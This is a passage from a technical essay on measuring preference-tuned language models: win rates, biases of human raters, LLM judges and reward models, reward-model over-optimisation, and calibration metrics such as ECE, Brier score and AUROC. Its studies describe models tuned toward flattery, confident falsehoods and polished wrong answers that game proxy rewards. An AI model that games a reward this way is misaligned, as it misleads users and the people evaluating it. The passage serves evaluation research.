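$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_0$ is the opponent, and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. If $h$ converts the probability to log-odds, the result is the average reward plus a constant, but only where the Bradley-Terry model holds.

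The proof holds whatever the judge's reasons for preferring an answer. In the earlier question about the Hundred Years' War, A is the curt "116 years" and B is the pleasant paragraph that gives the length as one hundred years. Suppose the opponent always answers "about a century", and a judge who doesn't look anything up prefers A to that answer 50% of the time and B 70% of the time. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B otherwise has a win rate of 58%. If tuning makes it always give B, its win rate rises to 70% and all its answers are false. The new win rate accurately measures what this judge prefers, which is all the theorem guarantees.

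An evaluator can also have good reasons to reject one of the conditions, since useful measures can fail them. Accuracy against an answer key averages over prompts and answers in the required way, but it fails the preference condition because it doesn't depend on the judge. The win rate in the worst-served language group fails the proportionality condition because it doesn't depend on results in any other group.

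### What human raters reward

If people reliably preferred true answers, a win rate would indicate factual accuracy without an answer key. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this on news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another group marked each text for ten kinds of error. By the study's estimates, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

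The raters may have missed many of the errors. To test this, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Crowdworkers also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

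Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Raters may reward an assertive tone, or better answers may come across as more assertive. The experiment with hidden instructions is stronger evidence because it changed the tone deliberately, though the "expert" labels came from the researchers, who knew what they were looking for. Reward models can also learn to give higher scores to answers that state confidence, which affects calibration, as a later section describes.

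### What LLM judges reward

An LLM judge can check facts without fatigue, and a developer can specify what it looks for. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) rewrote Arena-Hard-Auto's instructions so that the judge scored five criteria separately as well as giving an overall verdict. They did this with four judges and averaged each criterion's correlation with the overall score.

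| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The same judge gave all the scores, so a favourable first impression could have raised them all. The team also compared only a few models, from one with 125 million parameters to versions of GPT-4. Across such a range, the better models tend to be better at nearly everything, so a judge whose preferences depended only on correctness could still produce a high correlation for style.

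A second experiment avoids this problem by changing one thing at a time. Feuer and colleagues took their top-scoring model's answers and altered them all in the same way. For the factual test, they changed one important fact in each answer themselves, for example by turning "always" into "never". GPT-4o mini made the other changes, with instructions to leave the factual claims alone.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
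|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A model with a score of 40 would thus fall to about 35 if every answer contained an important error, and to below 2 if every answer were sarcastic. The comparison is uneven, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the error affects only one. A person might also prefer a polite answer with one mistake to an obnoxious answer with none. But the 13% drop matters even without the comparison, because a model could put a serious mistake in every answer and make up the lost points with a modest improvement in presentation.

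In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used the second version of Arena-Hard-Auto to test the effect of telling the judge to prefer an accurate answer even if the other was more helpful. GPT-4.1 judged fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. With the new instructions, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell only from 53.5 to 53.0, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 26.9% of prompts.

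Most of that change was noise. When Yorke reran the original instructions with nothing altered, 21.2% of outcomes changed, even at temperature zero. After allowing for the noise in both set-ups, the accuracy instructions accounted for a further 6.7 points. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. With only two models, the result can't show whether the instructions would matter for a pair that differs more in accuracy, and agreement between runs doesn't show which verdicts are right. But the reruns do show that a single verdict from this judge is poor evidence about a single answer. Where the original verdict was a tie, a rerun changed the outcome 43% of the time, against about 5% where it was a strong preference.

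LLM judges look more dependable when they answer a narrower question. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models classify 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or not. Prompt design rarely affected the judges' accuracy, but detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. An evaluator who grades both checkpoints with such a judge should therefore use the same judge and prompt for both, and should not compare the resulting error rates with those from another judge.

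### Win rates against tests with known answers

A win rate could still predict qualities that judges don't reward if those qualities tend to improve along with the ones they do. Feuer and colleagues first looked at eight leading models. Scores on LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with answer keys, correlated at 0.94 with each other. Arena-Hard-Auto scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes in Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. With only eight models, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the relationship with HELM could still be strong.

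The team then built SOS-Bench (short for "Substance Outweighs Style"), which combines 19 existing tests, grouped into world knowledge, instruction-following and safety. It has 152,380 questions, all with known answers. The team used it to compare three Llama 3 8B checkpoints before and after DPO. Each checkpoint came from SFT on a different data set (a Tülu mixture, Magpie or UltraChat), and all three received DPO on the same preference data, UltraFeedback.

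| Checkpoint | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tülu SFT + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie SFT + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat SFT + DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score by 8.1, 22.8 and 4.6 points, while world knowledge fell by 1.0, 1.8 and 1.8. The 95% interval for each knowledge score is ±0.5, so the losses are probably not due to chance. The changes in instruction-following are all smaller than the uncertainty of about 3.5 points in each score. Safety improved clearly only for Magpie.

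The size of the preference gain was a poor predictor of the size of the loss. Magpie gained five times as much as UltraChat on Arena-Hard-Auto but lost the same amount of knowledge. Preference scores are even more misleading for comparing different models. The Tülu SFT checkpoint beat the Magpie one on knowledge, instruction following and safety, the three groups of tests with known answers, but its Arena-Hard-Auto score was less than a quarter of Magpie's. The same reversal appears after DPO.

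It is less clear how far the knowledge loss generalises. All the models had 8 billion parameters, and Feuer and colleagues cite earlier work that found such losses only in small models. They used the same preference data set for all three comparisons and expected that another could give different results. Some alternatives to DPO did better in the same experiment, though none improved on the starting checkpoint in every respect. Among the larger models described earlier, DPO lowered recall of facts in Tülu 3 and raised it in Olmo 3. Knowledge loss is therefore a real possibility to test for, but it does not consistently accompany a higher win rate.

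SOS-Bench does not appear to have been independently replicated, and the closest follow-up shares its first author. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measure how much of a judge's overall verdict is explained by its stated criteria. They argue that when judges depart from those criteria, a benchmark can produce a high-confidence ranking that is largely noise.

### What reward models learn from comparisons

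Reward models are trained on the same kinds of judgments and can exaggerate the preferences in them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of model-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each, strengthening that feature without changing anything else. Since any rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, they rewrote it again to remove the feature and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote became the human verdict.

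The four reward models and three LLM judges tested disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed more than half the time, usually because they gave the jargon-heavy or vague response a higher score and people preferred the other one. They agreed with people much more often on list formatting, where both favoured responses with lists.

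The LLM judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people and the reward models each chose it roughly 50% of the time. A developer who replaces human labellers with an LLM judge may therefore train a model to flatter more than the human labels would have. The reward models still disagreed with people on about 40% of the flattery pairs, because they often chose the flattering answer on different questions.

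Some of these biases can be traced to the training data. All four reward models were trained on the Skywork dataset. In a sample of 2,500 answer pairs from it, when only one answer used list formatting, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. That slight preference for jargon can't by itself explain the reward models' strong preference for it, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models turn weak patterns in the data into general rules.

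They also tried to correct the problem by adding training pairs in which the losing answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. The reward models' overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. The models had not been overrating either feature, so the new pairs made them underrate both. The average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed, so it would not have revealed either the original biases or their partial correction.

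The percentages are rough because they come from only 100 pairs per feature, all in English and from single exchanges. The human majority also shows which answer people prefer, not which is correct. People may prefer a specific answer to a vague one even if the specifics are wrong.

### When the reward keeps rising and quality does not

A reward model's errors matter more as a model is optimized harder against it. The simplest case is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a history question are polished paragraphs with wrong dates, and the reward model rates these above everything else. The chance that one of them is selected is 4% with 4 samples, 63% with 100 and 98% with 400. A few extra samples mostly help, because they give the reward model better answers to choose from,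 but with a large number it mostly selects answers it has overrated.

Researchers call this reward-model over-optimisation. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in a synthetic set-up where a "gold" reward model replaced human labellers. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised answers against a proxy, and tracked both scores. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Past a certain point it stalled or fell while the proxy score kept rising.

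Where that point lies depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from. Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling on the true gain in a simplified model, where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. If $p$ is 1%, then 3,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.9 standard deviations, and any divergence beyond about 4.1 is wasted or harmful. A hundred times as many comparisons raise the maximum gain only to 4.2 standard deviations and the maximum useful divergence to 8.7.

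To test the predicted growth, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its preference labels. They then applied best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of $M$, as predicted, and the curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well.

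This is a reason for evaluators to report the amount of preference data as well as the divergence, since a large divergence supported by few comparisons is a warning sign. The numbers don't transfer directly to a real training run, because the team selected among existing answers and didn't train a language model on the rewards. The gold standard was also another reward model, which may itself overrate polished errors, so a rising gold score doesn't prove that accuracy is rising.

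Changing the training method does not remove the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback delays the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

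The survey goes too far, though, in treating the eventual decline as inevitable whenever the reward is flawed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount. Its ranking is still perfect, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour the kind of answer that optimisation can easily produce more of. Depending on those errors, true quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An evaluator can't tell which of these is happening from the shape of the reward curve, and needs an independent measure of quality at several checkpoints during training.

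### Testing reward models on separate qualities

Finding a reward model's weaknesses before training anything with it would take less compute than finding them afterward. Early tests, which measured how often a reward model scored the better of two answers higher, did this poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. Newer tests score different qualities separately.

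*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, which tests how well a reward model represents six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Just before it produces a reward, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers. The team leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a simple classifier to predict each quality from those numbers. No reward model did well on all six. One of the best, based on Llama 3.1 8B, reached 87.3% on harmlessness in the harder version of the test but 51.5% on correctness, where random guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

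A good score here means that the reward model contains information about correctness, but the final step that computes the reward could ignore that information and rely on verbosity. To address this concern, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, used each to tune the same language model with PPO, and found correlations above 0.8 between the MRMBench scores and the tuned models' win rates on the matching qualities. But the ten reward models differed only in their starting model and amount of training data, so anything that improves with more data would have produced a correlation. The outcomes were also win rates, so the result for correctness partly reflects what a judge took to be correct.

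*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward model's choices with known answers. It contains 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one acceptable answer out of four. For factuality, two language models checked each answer independently, and the team kept only the answers on which the two models agreed. The sixth domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

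The separate scores can lead to a different choice than the average does. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5%, compared with 76.1% for the team's 70-billion-parameter reward model. On factuality, the reward model scored higher, at 81.3% compared with Gemini's 75.5%.

How well these scores predict results depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests. The average RewardBench 2 score correlated with the average result at 0.87, and factuality was the most predictive domain. The correlation was weaker for PopQA, which tests recall of short facts.

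In PPO training, however, a higher RewardBench 2 score did not reliably mean better results. The team used 17 of the reward models to tune the same SFT checkpoint, which averaged 54.1 across nine tests before PPO. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved on the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different starting model than the one being trained or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model rather than download the model itself. A high factuality score is a sensible requirement for a reward model, but it doesn't replace a factuality test of the language model trained with it.

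## Measuring calibration

Win rates and reward scores don't account for the tuned model's own confidence, so an evaluator has to collect it separately. The evaluator gives both checkpoints the same questions, records a confidence for each answer, marks the answer right or wrong, and uses a few formulas to summarise how well confidence matches correctness. The result depends heavily on where the confidence comes from.

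Some papers on preference tuning use "calibrated" in a different sense. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) calls the implicit reward in DPO calibrated when $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals the true reward divided by $\beta$. This condition concerns the scale of rewards, so a model could satisfy it and still be badly overconfident about facts.

### Which confidence to test

| Signal | Access needed | Cost per question | Suitable questions |
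|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | Token probabilities | One pass, no written answer | Multiple choice |
| Geometric mean probability | Token probabilities | Nothing beyond the answer | Short written answers |
| Verbalised confidence | Text only | A few extra words | Any with a gradable answer |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Typically 5 to 16 answers, plus a comparison of their meanings | Short written answers |

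**Option probability.** On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator reads the probability of each option's letter and rescales the four so that they sum to one. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, define the confidence in option $j$ as:

$$\hat p_j(x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(j\mid x)}{\sum_{k\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\pi_\theta(k\mid x)}$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.10, and C and D 0.05 each. The other 0.40 goes to words such as "Sure", which chat models often begin with. Rescaling the four letters' probabilities to sum to 1 raises the confidence in A to 0.67. This hides how much probability falls outside the letters, so that amount is worth reporting too, particularly if tuning has changed it.

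**Geometric mean probability.** For a written answer, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, multiply the probabilities of its $T$ tokens and take the $T$-th root:

$$\bar p = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/T}$$

If the three tokens in an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean is 0.71. Using the geometric mean keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. But it gives the typical probability of a token, and answers that score 0.71 are not necessarily right 71% of the time.

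**Verbalised confidence.** The evaluator can ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. This works on closed models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. In a hybrid method called P(True), the evaluator shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True" relative to "False". This requires a second query and access to token probabilities.

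**Agreement among samples.** If a model answers the same question ten times at a moderate temperature, and seven answers give the length of the Hundred Years' War as 116 years, two as 100 and one as 117, the agreement on 116 is 0.7. Semantic entropy summarises the whole spread. The evaluator groups answers that mean the same thing and computes

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c\log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Here it comes to 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all differed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, use a variant with five samples that weights each answer by its probability under the model. Entropy is not on a probability scale, so it can rank answers by uncertainty but can't go into a calibration error without a conversion.

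### Why the signals disagree

These signals can give very different results for the same model. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested three of them on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, using 1,500 short factual questions. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.83 with agreement among 16 samples, 0.60 with P(True) and 0.56 with verbalised confidence; random guessing would give 0.50. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.135 between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen option across 30 models and eight classification tasks.

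Part of the reason is that the signals measure different things. Token probability includes uncertainty about wording, so a model that splits its probability between "116" and "116 years" gets a lower confidence score even though the two answers mean the same thing. A stated percentage is itself generated text, and training may have led the model to write "95%" routinely. Agreement measures how much repeated answers vary, so a model that always answers "100 years" gets the maximum confidence score whether or not it is correct. Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers fairly well in base models and hardly at all in tuned ones, so a signal validated on a base model has to be validated again after tuning.

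Even a single measure of confidence can change with the text around the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its grade fixed and measured the answer's geometric mean probability in different contexts, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one also rose, from 0.57 to 0.76. The figure for stated confidence was 0.70 throughout, so stated confidence looked better than probability after the bare question but worse after the original prompt. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. If the purpose is to decide whether to trust a model's own answers, the sensible context is the prompt that produced them, and the report should print it in full.

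### Four measures and one example

Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $N$ be the number of answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

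Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. A model's expected Brier score is best when its confidence equals its probability of being right. If it is right 60% of the time, a confidence of 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, and a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.33.

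AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac12\,P(c^{+}=c^{-})$$

In this formula, $c^{+}$ is the confidence in the right answer and $c^{-}$ is the confidence in the wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

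The high-confidence error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong and have a confidence at or above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{HCE}_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau \text{ and } z_i=0]$$

Huang and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.95. The share of confident answers that are wrong is also useful. If a model reaches 0.95 confidence on only ten answers in a hundred and gets five of them wrong, its rate of confident errors over all answers is 5%, but half of its confident answers are wrong.

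Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after preference tuning. Before tuning, it answers 50 with a confidence of 0.6, getting 30 right, and the other 50 with a confidence of 0.9, getting 44 right. After tuning, it answers all 100 with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 76 right.

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 76% |
| ECE | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.173 | 0.219 |
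| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Errors at 0.95 or above | 0 | 24 |

Before tuning, the first group's accuracy matches its confidence and the second group's is 0.02 lower than its confidence, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. After tuning, there is only one gap, so the ECE is 0.95 − 0.76 = 0.19.

In the Brier score before tuning, the 30 right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the 20 wrong ones 0.36 each. The 44 right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the 6 wrong ones 0.81 each. The total is 17.3, or 0.173 per answer. After tuning, the 76 right answers contribute 0.0025 each and the 24 wrong ones 0.9025 each, for a total of 21.85, or 0.219 per answer.

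Pairing each of the 74 right answers with each of the 26 wrong ones gives 1,924 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 880 pairs, and the two tie in 864. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (880 + 432)/1,924 = 0.68. After tuning, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

This tuning modestly improved accuracy, but users can no longer use the model's confidence to choose which answers to trust. Before tuning, a user could act on only the 50 answers given at 0.9 confidence, six of which were wrong. Afterwards, the user has to accept all 100 answers, 24 of which are wrong, or none.

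Using a single threshold can also mislead. If the tuned model had given a confidence of 0.94 every time, it would have no errors at 0.95 or above, though its behaviour would be almost the same. Reporting counts at several thresholds, such as 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, helps avoid this problem. At 0.90, the example goes from 6 errors to 24.

### A perfect score for an uninformative model

If the tuned model learned to give 0.76 as its confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero, because 76% of its answers are right. Matta and colleagues prove more generally that any model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Xiao and colleagues give the extreme case of a random guesser on four-option questions, which puts 25% on each option, gets 25% right and has no calibration error.

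AUROC exposes the trick, since it stays at 0.50. The Brier score does too, and splitting it into three parts shows why:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_b-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $a$ is overall accuracy, and the split is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence. Reliability is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how well the confidence levels separate easy questions from hard ones, and higher resolution lowers the score. Before tuning, the three parts are 0.0002 − 0.0196 + 0.1924 = 0.173. If the tuned model always reported a confidence of 0.76, they would be 0 − 0 + 0.1824 = 0.182. That is better than 0.219 but worse than before tuning, despite higher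 accuracy and perfect ECE.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared confidence signals on the same 842 questions, of which Qwen2.5 models got 28% right. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten samples (0.033 against 0.068) because it stayed near the average accuracy. But its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147) because its resolution was half as large.

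A low overall ECE can also hide errors in opposite directions on different subjects. If the 50 harder questions in the example are about history and the 50 easier ones are about geography, then before tuning, a model that always gives a confidence of 0.74 has an ECE of 0 overall but 0.14 in each subject, because it is overconfident in history and underconfident in geography.

ECE also depends on accuracy, which complicates the comparison. A model that always gives 0.95 as its confidence has an ECE of 0.19 when 76% of its answers are right and 0.05 when 90% are, though in both cases its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between calibration error and accuracy across common models and tests. Preference tuning often changes accuracy, so average confidence is worth reporting separately for right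 and wrong answers. In the example, these averages are 0.78 for right answers and 0.67 for wrong ones before tuning, and 0.95 for both afterwards.

### Bins and small samples

Binning makes it possible to estimate ECE, but errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 50 answers with a confidence of 0.82, of which 45 are right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.88, of which 40 are right. The first group is underconfident by 0.08 and the second is overconfident by 0.08, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes both this problem and the opposite one, that averages over few answers are noisy.

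Noise raises ECE because the formula takes absolute values, so chance errors in different bins can't cancel. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 50 answers at 0.6 and 50 at 0.9 would score about 0.044 on average. The 0.01 in the example is therefore lower than a perfectly calibrated model would usually score, and a change from 0.01 to 0.04 would mean little. With 10,000 answers, the expected score falls to about 0.004. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias in a closely related binned measure fades only if the number of bins stays small relative to the number of answers.

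Measuring calibration without bins is worse, because tiny changes in confidence can then produce a large error, as Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) point out in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*. If the 50 answers at 0.6 instead had confidences of 0.6001, 0.6002 and so on, each would form its own group, and that half's calibration error would rise from 0 to about 0.48. With bins, this problem affects only answers near a bin's edge.

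The number of bins affected ECE in Ghosh and colleagues' data. Moving from 10 bins to 15 raised the ECE of one signal, a classifier reading the model's internal state, from 0.034 to 0.050, while that of stated confidence rose only from 0.033 to 0.037. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) instead uses ECESweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. But the method of estimating ECE matters much less than the context in which token probability is read. In Kim and Kang's experiments, changing the estimator moved the gap between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027 on average, compared with 0.287 for changing the context.

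The bootstrap used for win rates can also give a confidence interval for the difference in ECE between two checkpoints, as long as the resampling keeps both checkpoints' answers to each question together.

### From multiple choice to free text

Multiple choice is popular for calibration because, as *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) notes, correctness is unambiguous and confidence is well defined. It also leaves out many sources of error, because the model doesn't have to recall the answer, the possible mistakes are listed for it, and one letter stands for every way of phrasing an option. Kim and Kang found that the context effect on AUROC averaged 0.189 with free text but shrank to 0.043 on two tests in multiple-choice form. A checkpoint that does well on multiple choice therefore needs a separate calibration test on written answers.

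Studies also differ in which answer options they include when computing ECE. Some include only the option the model ranks first. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) includes all four, so three quarters of the confidences belong to wrong options. ECE values computed in these two ways aren't comparable.

For free-text answers, measured calibration depends on how the answers are graded. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by about 11 points, which makes any overconfident model look even more overconfident. Grading by meaning is fairer, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a semantic version of ECE for this reason. If a paragraph makes six claims and two are false, a single confidence score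 for the whole paragraph can't be marked right or wrong, so the evaluator has to grade the claims separately.

### How the prompt changes stated confidence

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that models use very little of the confidence scale they are given. When six models were asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, while the two Llama 4 models most often gave 90. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore include GPT-5.2's most common reply but exclude that of the Llama 4 models. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers somewhat better for every model tested, but a scale from 60 to 100 did worse than 0 to 100 because the replies clustered even more near the top.

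Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found the same bunching in three open reasoning models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the models gave high confidence to wrong answers too. They also compared reply formats in versions of Qwen3-8B trained to report confidence. On mathematics, the words "low", "medium" and "high" gave an ECE of 0.177, and numerical probabilities gave 0.141. On general reasoning the order reversed, with 0.241 for words and 0.328 for probabilities. No format was best everywhere, and evaluators who use words must choose how to convert them into numbers.

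The formats may not measure the same quantity. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, for their confidence as one of five labels, and for a decision to answer or pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Models that had stated a confidence of 90 or more still passed 27% of the time, although answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that changing the wording of the confidence request matters more than changing the wording of the question. Zhang and colleagues found that adding praise or criticism to the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models gave an answer 16 to 27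 points more confidence, depending on the method, when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied the same words.

An evaluator comparing two checkpoints should choose the confidence prompt in advance, use it for both checkpoints, and repeat the test with at least one other prompt format. If the tuned model looks worse calibrated in each format, the prompt is less likely to be the cause.

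Some replies contain no usable confidence. The usual practice, which *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) follows, is to compute accuracy on all answers and calibration only on those with a valid number. This can distort a before-and-after comparison if the earlier checkpoint omits the number on hard questions and the tuned one always supplies it. Computing calibration only on questions where both gave a number ensures that they are scored on the same questions. The report should also state how often each omitted it. Occasionally the comparison is impossible even when replies follow the format. Ghosh and colleagues declined to compare their base model's stated confidence with the tuned model's because the base model, which followed the five-label format on at least 99% of questions, used almost only two labels, "certain" and "no idea".

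## How preference tuning changes calibration and what restores it

Researchers broadly agree that finished assistants tend to be more overconfident than their base models. They disagree about which training stage is responsible, and the answer affects where a developer should look for a fix.

### Which stage does the harm

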